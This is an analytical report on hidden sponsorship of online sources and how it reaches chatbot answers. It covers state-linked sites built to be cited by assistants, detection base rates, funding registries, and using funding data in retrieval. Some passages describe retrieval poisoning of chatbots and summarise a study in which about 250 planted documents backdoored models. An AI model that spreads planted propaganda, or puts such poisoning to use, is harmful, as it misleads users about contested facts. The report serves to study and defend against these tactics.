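The intent behind Hanover has to be inferred, because Piro's agreement does not explicitly state that its work for Israel is meant to influence AI, as Responsible Statecraft notes. But Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", and the month before Hanover's site went live, Rosenberg advertised the firm's ability to affect what chatbots say about a brand. The site also has a file meant to help language models read it, though this is weak evidence by itself because many ordinary sites have one. Together with the titles phrased like questions, these facts make it likely that Piro had chatbots in mind, but they do not show that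 Israel asked for this.

Parscale's team told the news outlet Axios that it was "seeing success" but declined to provide data, according to the article that the Quincy Institute hosts. Several newsrooms checked for themselves whether chatbots cited the sites.

| Who tested | Whose sites | Assistants that cited them | Assistants that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Hanover | ChatGPT, Perplexity | None reported |
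| The Jerusalem Post | Hanover | Perplexity | Claude, Gemini, Grok |
| Drop Site | Clock Tower X | Perplexity, Copilot | None reported |
| Washington Examiner | Clock Tower X | None | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude |

These are small, informal tests of products that change from month to month. The Jerusalem Post asked "Is the IDF the most moral army?", which nearly repeats the title of a Hanover report, so the site was unusually likely to be cited. Politico used neutral questions. Perplexity cited the sites in every test where a citation appeared, which suggests the choice of product matters a good deal.

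A citation also doesn't show that the source changed the answer. Drop Site asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and cited one of Parscale's sites first, but it might have given the same answer without that site. To find out, researchers would have to ask the question many times with and without the site in the search results and compare the answers. None of the published tests did this.

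Disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis concluded that the campaign was working. Responsible Statecraft went further, saying the investigation showed that Copilot and Gemini had been "successfully trained" on the sites. Citations cannot show this, because a chatbot can cite a page it found through search without having been trained on it.

Drop Site also reported a finding that about 250 malicious documents can compromise a model. The finding comes from a study that Anthropic and two British institutes published in 2025. The researchers trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but did not test whether 250 articles could change what a model tells people about a war.

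Drop Site's coverage is strongly critical of Israel's war in Gaza. The Quincy Institute, which argues for a less military US foreign policy, hosts the investigation and publishes Responsible Statecraft, so these accounts are not independent of each other. The publishers' interests might affect how strongly they describe the results, but anyone can read the contract.

### State media, the Pravda network and gaps in the web

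A more systematic count comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank with the opposite, pro-Israel sympathies. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026) describes how FDD researchers put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in October and November 2025, ending each with "Cite your sources". State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the responses.

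Most of these sources were not hidden fronts. Al Jazeera alone accounted for 228 citations, and its Qatari funding is well known. FDD's own regional experts decided which outlets counted as state-aligned. They left out the BBC because it has editorial freedom, and included Al Jazeera because of its state funding, its ties to Qatar's ruling family and the country's restrictions on the press. FDD is a longstanding critic of Qatar, so it had a stake in how Al Jazeera was classified, which affected its result more than any other classification.

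Siskind attributes Al Jazeera's prominence to successful generative engine optimisation. The memo also gives the simpler explanation that Al Jazeera has a huge free archive and lets AI systems read it. Frequent citation doesn't show that anyone wrote a page for chatbots.

FDD's figures on the Pravda network are more relevant to disguised sources. The network's websites look like independent news portals but republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. Pravda sites or the Russian state agency TASS appeared in the citations for 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine, or about four questions, since FDD planned 20 neutral questions on each conflict. In one case Claude cited Pravda for the latest casualty figures, although the first 100 results of an ordinary Google search contained no Pravda page.

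Other studies of the network reached very different conclusions about its influence. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard had chosen claims that the network was spreading, and some of its prompts assumed the claims were true or asked for an article promoting them. It also has a commercial interest in the finding, because AI companies might buy its ratings.

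Alyukov and colleagues found much less in a 2025 study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Of the answers they collected from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. The researchers attribute these references to "data voids", subjects with little reliable information. If only Pravda sites have reported a rumour, a search for it will find those sites, whether or not anyone designed them to reach a chatbot.

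Newspapers all over the world report casualty figures in Ukraine, so these do not look like such a void. But Siskind cites a survey by BuzzStream, a public relations firm, in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles, and this leaves a gap for chatbots. Hanover may exploit a narrower gap with its titles. Journalists have written a lot about Gaza, but few reputable publishers have a page on whether Israel's army is the world's most moral. If gaps explain most of these citations, publishing a good, freely available page on the same question might help as much as detecting the propaganda.

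The chatbots' answers were often more balanced than the pages they cited. ChatGPT wrote that more than 50% of Gaza was under Israeli control and linked to an Al Jazeera headline giving 70% and another page giving 81%. Siskind calls this a "serious factual divergence". But the two figures measure different things, because the 81% includes areas under displacement orders, and both are consistent with "more than 50%". This suggests that counting citations can overstate how much a source influences an answer. Siskind's main concern is that careful users who click the link to check the answer will read something more extreme.

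### The signs, and who can check them

Investigators exposed Hanover and Burke through ordinary signs of provenance. Software can check most of these signs, but a sponsor can easily remove the ones that are easiest for software to check.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Can a model check it automatically? | How easily can a sponsor fake or avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bylines | All of Hanover's reports | Yes | Very easily, with invented names |
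| Experts unaware of their affiliation | Burke's list of experts | Only in part. It can find that someone has died, but usually a person has to ask. | With difficulty, once someone asks |
| Copied text | 34 of 36 sampled Burke articles | Yes, if the original is in a searchable index | Easily, by rewriting the text |
| Site age | Burke registered its web address in February 2025 | Yes, from registration records and web archives | Dates on a page are easy to fake, but a registration record is harder to change |
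| Site ownership | Coca-Cola's headquarters in the registration of its scientists' network | Sometimes, though many registries no longer show owners' names | Easily, by registering through an agency |
| Publication rate | More than 30 Hanover reports a day on 12 and 13 August | Yes | Easily, by publishing more slowly |
| Translation traces | A Burke article on German politics | In part. It can spot an odd phrase but not explain it. | Easily, with better translation |
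| Sponsor notices | The foot of Hanover's and Clock Tower X's pages | Yes, if the software keeps the footer | By leaving the notice out, which may break the law |

The sign of translation was the phrase "the Svetofor coalition", which referred to the German government known in Germany as the traffic-light coalition after its parties' colours. *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and a German or English writer was unlikely to use it. The phrase suggests that the text was translated from a Slavic language, but several Slavic languages have the word, so it does not identify the writer's country, let alone a sponsor.

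Dates need cross-checking. Hanover's report on racial bias is dated 25 June, six weeks before the site reportedly began publishing. The report may have been drafted then, but the date makes the institute look older than it is. OpenAI dated the earliest Burke articles in its sample to September 2025, while Quiroz-Gutierrez found nothing published on archived copies of the site before October. The articles may have been backdated, or the archive, which saves pages only from time to time, may have missed them.

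Journalists also tested whether a machine had written Hanover's text. The detection program GPTZero classified 11 of 12 reports as AI-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence. A rival program, Pangram, gave the same result for all three reports that 404 Media submitted. The companies that sell these programs benefit when people trust them. Even a correct result would reveal little about sponsorship, since honest organisations use language models too. The editorial defending the glyphosate review began as an AI draft, and its authors disclosed this.

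A sponsor notice is the most informative of these signs because it names the sponsor, but models do not always mention it. Drop Site asked five assistants for the latest news from Paxpoint.org, a Parscale site with such a notice at the foot of its pages. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli sponsorship, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. The question named the site, which gave the assistants a reason to look into it that a user's question about Gaza would not.

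Asking a model what it already knows about a source is less reliable. When FDD's researchers gave Claude a list of outlets and asked which were state-aligned, it missed Press TV, which the Iranian state owns, and added Cuba's news agency, which was not on the list. A model is even less likely to know about an institute that is a week old. *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (Thakker, 2026) reported another such website within weeks of Hanover.

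### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1 in 100 sites is a front, and a detector built from these signs catches 80% of fronts but also flags 5% of honest sites. Out of 10,000 sites, it would flag 80 of the 100 fronts and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 14% of its 575 flags would be correct.

The detector is still useful for choosing which sites to check by hand. About one in seven flagged sites would be a front, compared with one in a hundred sites picked at random. But a system that automatically deleted every flagged site would remove about six honest sites for each front.

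Many of those honest sites would belong to people who already struggle to be heard. A new charity has a new website, a research group in Kyrgyzstan may publish in imperfect English, and an organisation of political exiles may withhold its writers' names to protect their families. Old, prestigious publications can show some of these signs too. *The Economist*, for example, publishes most of its articles without bylines.

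The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common fronts are. In Tang and colleagues' study of Chinese buyers' questions, well over 1 in 100 of the cited pages were paid promotions. If 1 site in 10 is a front, 64% of the same detector's flags are correct. At the original 1 in 100, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct flags from 14% to 45%. Nobody has measured the real share of fronts across the web, so a detector's accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of fronts and honest sites would be a poor guide to how often its flags are correct in practice.

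Requiring another sign helps if the signs are independent. Suppose the detector's 575 flagged sites go through a further, independent test with the same error rates. It would keep 64 of the 80 fronts and about 25 of the 495 honest sites, so 72% of the remaining flags would be right. But honest sites that show one sign often show others. A new charity run by volunteers may have no bylines, a recently registered web address and clumsy English. If half of the flagged honest sites also failed the further test, about 248 would remain and only 21% of the flags would be right. Either way, the further test would miss 16 of the fronts the detector had caught.

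A detector like this would not find a real professor with a hidden grant. The professor exists, knows about the affiliation and writes original, fluent articles at a normal pace. The university's website is decades old. The articles carry no sponsor notice because the professor has not disclosed the sponsor. The Harvard review that the sugar industry paid for in the 1960s would have passed every check in the table.

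If 300 of the 9,900 sites without the marks of a front publish the work of such professors, the detector would flag about 15 of them, the same 5% rate as for their honest colleagues and for reasons unrelated to the grants. It would catch 95 of the 400 sources with hidden sponsors, or 24%, instead of the 80% in its specification. It would flag Hanover partly because Hanover names its sponsor, and pass most of the professors because they don't name theirs. Catching the professors would require a record of the payments.

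## What funding records show and what they miss

Governments and publishers keep public records of many payments, but they set them up to collect tax, police lobbying or show patients who pays their doctors, rather than to help people judge sources. Each record covers only certain payers and recipients. In the 1960s, the sugar industry paid about $49,000 in 2016 dollars for its review. A food trade association that paid a professor that much for a review today would not have to name the professor in any of these records.

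### Who has to report what

| Record | Who reports, and what | How soon | Can a program query it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing-interest statements in PubMed, the US index of medical papers | Journals may pass on what authors declared | Usually with the article's entry | Yes |
| Crossref, where publishers register their papers | Publishers may add funders' names and grant numbers | Usually at publication | Yes |
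| OpenAlex, a free index of research | Its staff compile funders and authors' employers from Crossref and other sources | Continuously | Yes |
| Open Payments, a US government database | Makers of drugs and medical devices report payments to US doctors, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals | By 30 June of the next year, or up to four years later for some research on new products | Yes |
| Form 990, the US non-profit tax return | Most non-profits report their income, grants, top salaries and largest contractors, but public copies usually omit donors' names | 4½ to 10½ months after the financial year ends, plus processing time | Yes, if the return was electronic |
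| US foreign-agents register | Firms and people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments and other foreign clients file contracts, payments and materials | Within 10 days of taking the work, then every six months | Yes |
| US lobbying register | Lobbyists report clients, subjects and approximate fees | Within 45 days of starting, then quarterly | Yes |
| EU Transparency Register | Organisations that lobby EU institutions report clients and costs, and non-commercial ones name their largest donors | Yearly | Partly, through downloadable files |
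| Think-tank funding trackers | Researchers compile the donor lists that think tanks publish | Irregularly | It varies |

A program can query most of these, but it can easily misread an empty result. In PubMed, a missing competing-interest statement often reflects the journal's habits rather than the authors' finances. The statement isn't among the 13 pieces of information that journals must supply when they submit an article electronically. Rogus and colleagues found statements for 9% of articles from 2016 and 43% of articles from 2021, including statements that the authors had no conflicts.

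They also read 3,888 articles from the 40 journals with the highest impact. Of the 1,174 articles that disclosed a financial tie in the text, 63% had a statement in PubMed. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had sent PubMed statements for one of its 37 articles with disclosed ties, while *Cell* and the *BMJ* had sent them for all of theirs. The rate was 84% for original research but only 53% for review articles, where readers depend most on the authors' judgement. PubMed's statements never included ties that appeared only in a paper's funding or acknowledgements section, where the glyphosate review mentioned Monsanto's help.

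Crossref and OpenAlex record who funded a project, but not who else pays its authors. If a drug company paid for a trial and the publisher included that in the paper's metadata, a search would find it. The search would not find a lecture fee that the same company paid to the lead author.

Open Payments lists lecture fees. In *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations*, Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky (2026) used it to check speakers and their co-authors at two meetings of an American surgeons' society. They found 165 people who had received more than $10,000 from industry in the previous two years, and about half had disclosed no tie at the meeting. One had received over $1.35 million. Some of the undisclosed payments may have had nothing to do with the talks, since the researchers counted "no relevant disclosures" as non-disclosure. They argue that the audience should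 decide what is relevant.

Chhabra and colleagues could use Open Payments to check only 683 of the 1,588 authors on the programme, because they had to leave out foreign doctors, trainees and researchers who were not physicians. The database also covers only medical companies, so it would not have recorded Coca-Cola's gift to the professors who played down diet.

The lobbying register makes it easy to see one firm's clients side by side. *Consulting Firm Lobbied for Town Hit by Climate Disaster* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that the Ferguson Group represented the town and a fossil fuel group at the same time. But the register covers only contacts with officials and the work behind them, so a firm that only writes newspaper articles or commissions studies for the public does not have to register as a lobbyist. If its client is a foreign government, the firm usually has to register as a foreign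 agent, as the firm behind the Hanover Institute did.

The EU register is formally voluntary, but lobbyists have to join it before they can meet a commissioner. A think tank has to name a donor there only if the gift exceeds both €10,000 and a tenth of the think tank's budget. A think tank with a budget of €5 million could therefore take €400,000 from an oil company without naming the company.

### Matching names

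To use a funding record, someone has to match the name on a paper or website to the name in the record. Chhabra and colleagues had trouble matching surgeons who had married, used a nickname or published under a westernised name. The US government gives doctors identification numbers, but conference programmes rarely include them. Matches can also be wrong. Open Payments lists payments to Madan, one of the three researchers, that probably went to someone else with the same name, and nobody has corrected the entry.

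Organisations can also be hard to match to their funding records. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, does not publicise its donors on its website, according to Truthout. Its tax returns are filed under the name of its parent, the Third Way Foundation, so a search for the institute's name could miss them, and a search for "Third Way" could return a separate think tank with that name. Advancing American Freedom, founded by the former US vice-president Mike Pence, consists of two legal bodies that share a website and some officers. Consumer Watchdog's *Fossil Fuel Front Group Field Guide* (2026) notes that the group's publications do not always specify which body is responsible.

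### Donors who do not appear

American charities list their larger donors on an attachment to Form 990 called Schedule B. Private foundations have to make the donors' names public, but most other charities may remove them from the public copy. Since 2020, trade associations and advocacy groups have not had to give donors' names even to the IRS.

Researchers get around this by checking the donor's return instead. A non-profit has to publish the larger grants it makes to other organisations, so its return may show a grant even when the recipient's return doesn't name the donor. The Buckeye Institute, a think tank in Ohio, does not disclose its donors, but Consumer Watchdog found grants to it of $35,000 to $40,000 a year in a foundation's returns. A natural gas executive sits on the foundation's board and is also the institute's vice-chair.

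Some people think anonymity gives donors valuable protection. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state's attorney general their unredacted Schedule B donor lists. The foundation, part of the oil and chemicals billionaire Charles Koch's political network, argued that its donors had faced threats and that the rule would deter donations. California said it needed the lists to detect fraud and would keep them confidential, though it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential schedules online. The court ruled six to three that the state had burdened donors' freedom of association without good reason, since it hardly used the lists in investigations.

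California's lists were already meant to be confidential, so the ruling did not hide names that the public could see before. It affects future laws, because a state that demands donor lists must now show that it has tailored the demand narrowly to its purpose. The dissenting judges objected that most donors faced no such threats. The principle also protects people who are not billionaires. It goes back to a 1958 case in which Alabama demanded the membership list of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. The American Civil Liberties Union supported the foundation in 2021.

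### Pass-through funds

A pass-through fund takes in donations and makes grants under its own name, so the original donor does not appear. The most common kind is the donor-advised fund. Common Dreams (2022) explains that donors "advise" the fund on which charities should receive their money, but the fund makes the final decision. Donors may use one for convenience, tax reasons or to avoid requests from other charities. Left-leaning donors also use them, for example through the Tides Foundation.

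Suppose an oil executive gives $1 million to such a fund, which then gives $1 million to an institute that opposes climate laws. The fund's public return lists the grant to the institute but not the executive's name, and the institute's public return need not name the fund. A researcher who checks the fund's return can therefore trace the institute's money to the fund, but not to the executive.

Reporting about climate policy has often featured two American funds, DonorsTrust and Donors Capital Fund. Physics Today's *Columbia Journalism Review affirms coverage of "secretive climate-denial funding network"* (2013) relays the *Guardian*'s report that anonymous donors had given $120 million to more than 100 groups that disputed climate science. Common Dreams reports that the two funds gave such groups $20.6 million from 2014 to 2020, including $13.3 million to the Heartland Institute in Chicago.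 The totals cover different years and groups, so they do not show that the funding fell.

Sometimes a researcher can see money enter and leave a fund but cannot tell which donor's money went to which recipient. The hedge fund manager Paul Singer's firm holds about $1.58 billion of shares in Suncor, one of the oil companies that Boulder is suing. According to Consumer Watchdog, Singer's foundation paid $477.5 million into a donor-advised fund between 2018 and 2024. National Philanthropic Trust, which administers that fund, gave $12.4 million over the same period to nine organisations that later filed briefs supporting the oil companies.

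The grants equal 2.6% of what Singer's foundation paid into the trust, so its money could have covered all of them. It could also have covered none, because the trust manages accounts for many other donors. Consumer Watchdog acknowledges that the fund's structure hides whether Singer's money paid for the grants, but it is less careful in its summary, which counts 16 organisations with "direct funding from ExxonMobil or from entities linked to" Singer. Eleven have ties to Exxon and one received money from Singer's own foundation, so at least four of the 16 must qualify only through the trust.

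Pass-through money can make up most of a small group's income. The Center for Environmental Accountability, founded in 2022, operates from a rented mailbox in a Texas strip mall and has filed a brief in the Suncor case. It had received about $2.4 million by the end of 2024. Consumer Watchdog traced $675,000 of that to two named non-profits, but nearly $1.45 million, or 60%, came from a donor-advised fund that does not identify its donors.

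Funding records outside the United States often show even less. British charities generally do not have to name their donors in their accounts. SEJ's *How a 'Pro-Climate' Charity Channelled Cash to a Koch-Funded Think Tank* relays a DeSmog report about Founders Pledge, a London charity that passes on entrepreneurs' donations and runs a climate fund. DeSmog reported that the charity facilitated an £830,000 donation to the Mercatus Center, a conservative American think tank. Someone who saw only the charity's name might think a climate organisation was supporting Mercatus.

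Consultancy fees are harder still to trace, because a company that pays for advice usually does not have to publish the adviser's name. *Oil Industry Consultant Joins Climate Denial Group Run by Tory Peer* (Barnett, 2026) describes Kathryn Porter as a consultant to the fossil fuel industry who often appears on British television and radio as an "independent" energy expert. A self-employed consultant is independent of any one employer but may still depend on an industry for work. Britain's register of consultant lobbyists covers contact with ministers and the most senior civil servants, so giving interviews does not require registration.

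### Canada Action's accounts

Even simple accounts can correct a misleading impression. Canada Action, which campaigns for oil and gas, calls itself "a grassroots, federally registered, not-for-profit movement". Cody Battershill, a Calgary estate agent, founded it in 2012. Its advertisements have covered Toronto's trams with the message that the world's oil and gas should be Canadian.

*'Grassroots' Pro-Industry Group Receives Millions in Sponsorship Money, Financial Records Show* (Noakes, 2026) gives figures for the group's revenue in 2024. "Sponsorships" brought in over $2.9 million, while donations came to $15,604, or 0.5% of revenue. The donations would not have paid for much advertising, and if a typical donor gave $50, they came from about 300 people.

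The records show the size of the sponsorships but not who the sponsors were. The oil and gas companies Cenovus and ARC Resources contributed in earlier years, with ARC giving $100,000, so similar companies probably paid in 2024. Shane Gunster, a communications professor at Simon Fraser University, told Noakes that the gap suggests large businesses are the main supporters. Gunster calls this a "subsidized public", in which companies find people who already agree with them and pay to amplify their views.

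That is a kind of industrial selection, so Battershill and the group's followers may believe everything they post. The accounts do give reason to doubt that the group's visibility reflects public opinion, because companies paid for most of it. Canada Action did not respond to Noakes. The figures for 2024 became public in November 2026, after the group had campaigned for almost two more years.

### What a search finds that the papers leave out

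In their study of 295 papers on social media, Bak-Coleman and colleagues also measured how much a reader misses by relying on what authors disclose. They looked at whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked there, or collaborated with the companies' staff. They used OpenAlex and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand. A tie counted if it fell within the journal's reporting period, which was three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

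A reader could identify a tie in 20% of the papers from the authors' affiliations, the competing-interest statement or the acknowledgements. The search raised that share to 49%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, about 95 (42%) had a disclosable tie.

Joint work was the most common kind of tie, and some readers will find it less worrying than money. A scientist who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher may have no reason to favor the company. The measure also counts a tie to any of the four companies, even if the paper being assessed is about a competitor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that the journals' rules call for disclosure in these cases too. The researchers did not release their data because it would have identified the scientists, so outsiders cannot check the individual judgements.

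Only 21% of authors had a tie, but they tended to publish more, so their names appear on half the papers. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. A program that checked a random author would usually find no tie, but authors with six or more of these papers almost always had one.

Of 80 academics who had edited papers in the collection, 34% also had ties, and none of the published papers disclosed them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. That estimate is less certain than the 49% figure because it relies on anonymous reviewers resembling the 82 who agreed to be named.

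Many editors publish CVs that list their grants, which let the researchers test their own method. Of the years in which a CV listed company funding, 14% (interval 5% to 25%) also appeared in the usual public data, which are published funding statements and company announcements. The true share may be lower, because CVs can omit grants and neither the CVs nor the public data reliably show consulting, shares or unrestricted gifts. But a search that also read CVs would have found every year in this comparison.

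### What a clean search is worth

We can use the 14% figure to estimate roughly how reassured a reader should be after searching for a scientist's industry ties and finding none. The figure is for funded years, so applying it to people is only an illustration.

Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a scientist has a hidden tie. Out of 200 such scientists, 100 have one. The search exposes 14 of them and finds nothing on the other 86, or on the 100 who have no tie. Of the 186 scientists with a clean result, 86 have a hidden tie, or 46%, so a clean result lowers the reader's suspicion by four percentage points.

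The table repeats the calculation for other starting suspicions and better searches, assuming that the search never reports a tie that does not exist.

| Suspicion before the search | After a clean search that finds 14% of ties | After one that finds 50% | After one that finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 46% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 77% | 67% | 29% |

Ties that span several funded years are easier to find, because each year is another chance for the tie to surface. If a scientist had five such years, each with an independent 14% chance of being visible, a search would find the tie 53% of the time, and finding nothing would lower a 50% suspicion to 32%. But the years are unlikely to be independent, since a scientist who leaves a company out of one paper will probably leave it out of the next. The remaining suspicion should therefore probably be between 32% and 46%,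 the figure for a single funded year.

In the earlier example, a safety study had a 40% chance of having a hidden sponsor, and its report of "no harm" raised the probability that the product was safe to 65%. If a search of this quality found no sponsor, the chance of a hidden sponsor would fall to 36% and the probability that the product was safe would rise to 66%.

Finding a tie is much stronger evidence than finding none, as long as the match is right. Suppose 5% of scientists have a hidden tie, the search finds 14% of those, and it wrongly matches 2% of the other scientists to a namesake's payments. Out of 10,000 scientists, the search would correctly flag 70 and wrongly flag 190. Only about 27% of the accusations would be true, so someone should check each match by hand before publishing it.

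### Having a language model read the disclosures

Language models can at least collect the ties that authors disclose. DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research*, tested a tool called InfluenceMapper on 2,046 studies that the cancer agency IARC had included in its reviews of benzene, cobalt and the sweetener aspartame. The two largest earlier analyses of this kind, done by hand, covered 510 and 373 articles.

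A separate program first extracts each paper's author list and end matter, including acknowledgements and funding statements. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, trained further on 7,861 annotated biomedical papers, then lists every organisation it finds there. It sorts each organisation's relationship to the study into 12 types, such as funding it or supplying data, and its relationship to each author into 28 types. The researchers selected the industry bodies and checked each tie against the paper. The table shows the tool's precision, which is the share of reported ties that were in the paper.

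| Type of tie to industry | Benzene | Cobalt | Aspartame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded the study | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Employed an author or gave them a board seat or shares | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Hired an author as a consultant | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Gave an author a research grant | 83% | 59% | 54% |

The tool was almost always right about who had funded a study, but nearly half of the author grants it reported for aspartame were wrong. These errors matter because a false tie to a named scientist does more harm than a false tie to a paper. For each substance, between 4% and 8% of the studies disclosed industry funding.

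Precision does not show how many ties the tool missed, and DeBono and colleagues did not measure that number. The tool's extraction software failed to capture the employer of roughly half the authors. In 52 studies, the researchers found an author who worked for industry but had disclosed no relationship with any organisation.

The model was also poor at telling industry bodies from academic and government ones, so people had to classify them. Of 3,254 organisations, they identified 320 as industry or industry-funded and 1,442 as universities or government bodies. They could not classify the other 1,492, or 46%. Industry-funded bodies often have vague names, such as the Benzene Health Research Consortium. Another example from DeBono and colleagues is the Center for Truth in Science, which supports research on glyphosate and other disputed chemicals without transparently disclosing its own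 funders. InfluenceMapper can show that such a center paid for a study, but finding out who funds the center requires other records.

### Databases that campaigners make

Campaigners do much of the work of linking these records. DeSmog runs databases on climate disinformation, agribusiness, public relations firms and the Koch network. Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, published its guide in August 2026, before the Supreme Court heard the Suncor case. In it, the group reports that 25 of the 38 organisations that filed briefs for the oil companies had financial ties to the defendants, the wider fossil fuel industry or foundations that have funded climate denial.

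The guide collects tax filings that a reader would otherwise have to find one at a time, and links to many of them. Its total of 25 is less informative than it looks. It includes Shell, the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce, whose interests are obvious and which the guide does not profile. The most common tie is to the Bradley Foundation, a general conservative funder that supported 16 of the groups. A legal group might have received its money for work unrelated to oil. The guide also does not apply the same test to the briefs on Boulder's side, so a reader cannot tell whether 66% is unusual.

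Consumer Watchdog supports Boulder, and its guide mixes the funding records with arguments about the case. Entries labeled "Claim" give the groups' view that climate lawsuits try to set national energy policy through the courts, and those labeled "Fact" give the plaintiffs' answer. That dispute is still before the Supreme Court, so a program that collected the guide's "Fact" entries would treat one side's legal argument as settled.

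People targeted by such investigations object to them. Bradley (2026), in *DeSmog Backfires Again (fundraising help for 'skeptic' organizations?)*, calls DeSmog's investigations "hit pieces" and writes that the Heartland Institute used one to raise money. Bradley also has a stake, because he founded the Institute for Energy Research, which gave $175,000 to the group with the Texas mailbox. The figures in a tax return don't depend on his interest or DeSmog's.

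Conservatives also keep lists. In October 2025, Americans for Public Trust published a report on five foreign charities that fund American policy groups. The Nebraska Attorney General (2026) then published a letter urging the US Justice Department to investigate 37 organisations in that report for possible breaches of the foreign-agents law. An earlier letter from 26 state attorneys general had named two others, including the Center for Climate Integrity, which compiled the oil documents in *Climate Fraud 101*. DeSmog's entry *Americans for Public Trust (APT)* describes the group as closely tied to Leonard Leo, a conservative legal activist whose network also funded nine of the organisations in Consumer Watchdog's guide.

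The two sides sometimes use each other's work. Consumer Watchdog's entry on the Buckeye Institute, for example, links to InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's database. A tie that opposing databases both report, backed by a public filing, is about as reliable as this kind of evidence gets. The two sides disagree mainly about what a tie means.

### From "funded by" to "front for"

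The guide's entry on the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank in California and Washington, shows how a funding record can lead to an accusation of deception. The record is not in dispute. Stand Together Trust, which Charles Koch founded, gave the institute $250,000 in 2024. The institute lists 18 donors on its website, including the trust and Arnold Ventures, whose co-founder John Arnold made a fortune trading natural gas. Consumer Watchdog mentions that the institute discloses both donors.

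The entry then moves from "Origins and Fossil Fuel Ties" to "History of Fronting for the Fossil Fuel Industry", which describes what the institute advocates. The institute accepts climate science, wants continued oil and gas production alongside nuclear power and carbon capture, and opposes lawsuits that would make oil companies pay for climate damage. These positions may suit Koch, but the section offers no evidence that Koch or any company asked for them, edited them or hid its support. It contains nothing comparable to Coca-Cola's emails, which showed the company choosing its scientists' leaders and editing their mission statement.

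Other ties in the entry are more distant. A former Exxon executive sits on the institute's board, which is relevant and public. A partner in the institute's annual conference has received Koch money, which reveals little about the institute. The entry also lists $340,000 from National Philanthropic Trust, "connected to billionaire investor Paul Singer", although by the guide's own account nobody can trace Singer's money through the trust. The trust is not on the institute's donor list, possibly because some listed donors gave through accounts there and appear under their own names. The list does include the adviser behind one such gift, which came from the Chicago Community Foundation "at the recommendation of Builders Vision".

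Hewlett Foundation's *Breakthrough Institute* records a $250,000 grant in 2017 for general operating costs. Hewlett is a major funder of efforts to cut emissions, and it described the institute as a "center-right think tank". If a grant of that size made an institute a front for its donor, Breakthrough would also have been a front for a supporter of emissions cuts.

Consumer Watchdog still has a point about incentives. Koch's trust presumably funded the institute because it liked the institute's work, and such funding can amplify one side of a debate. Supreme Court rules require outside groups to disclose who paid for preparing a brief, but not who pays their general costs, so judges would not learn of the grant from the institute's brief.

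In *Funders*, an older page, the Breakthrough Institute promises to accept gifts only from donors "without a financial interest in our work". Readers can fairly ask whether Stand Together Trust, founded by the head of an oil-refining company, meets that condition. The older page lists Hewlett but not the trust, while the current list has the trust but not Hewlett. The donors may have changed because the institute's views did, or the other way round, but the lists don't show which.

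A fair entry could say that a trust founded by Koch is one of the institute's disclosed donors, that the institute opposes lawsuits against oil companies, and that no public evidence shows the donor directing the institute's work. American law makes the same distinction between funding and direction when the money is foreign. A group that takes a foreign grant becomes a foreign agent only if it acts at the foreign party's request or under its direction or control, and the attorneys general would need to show this for each organisation named in their letters.

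The online version, Consumer Watchdog's *The Breakthrough Institute* (2026), reduces the funding to two tags, "Koch" and "NPT" (National Philanthropic Trust). The page's web address contains "front-group". A language model that received only the address and a short passage would have the accusation but neither the evidence for it nor the donor list that complicates it.

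## Where funding information can enter retrieval, and what goes wrong

A chatbot developer could use information about who paid for a source at five points: to exclude sources, to rank them lower, to attach a note for the model to read, to count sources with the same funder as one, or to tell the user who paid. Researchers have tested methods for the first four, but those methods used a source's reliability, type or repetition instead of its funding, so the results apply only partly here.

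### Six documents about a sweetener

Suppose a user asks whether a new sweetener is safe, and the search returns six studies:

- A publicly funded study found that the sweetener causes harm.
- Another publicly funded study found no harm.
- Two studies that declare funding from the sweetener's maker found no harm.
- A study that names a research centre as its funder found no harm. The centre gets its money from the maker.
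- An institute's study that names no funder found no harm.

The probabilities from the earlier safety example give each finding a weight. An independent finding of no harm multiplies the odds of safety by 3, and an independent finding of harm divides them by 7. A sponsored finding of no harm multiplies the odds by 1.24, and a finding of no harm with a 40% chance of a hidden sponsor multiplies them by 1.87. The table shows how confident a reader would be that the sweetener is safe after starting at 50%. It assumes the system has traced all three of the maker's studies.

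| Point of use | Input | Operation | Output | Belief in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The six studies | None | An answer that treats all six as independent | 97% |
| Exclusion | A list of funders to avoid | Delete the maker's three studies | An answer from the other three | 56% |
| Lower rank | A weight for each source | Multiply each study's match with the question by its weight, and keep the top three | An answer from those three | 56% |
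| Funding note | A line on who paid for each study | Give the model the line with the text | An answer that discounts the maker's studies | 60% |
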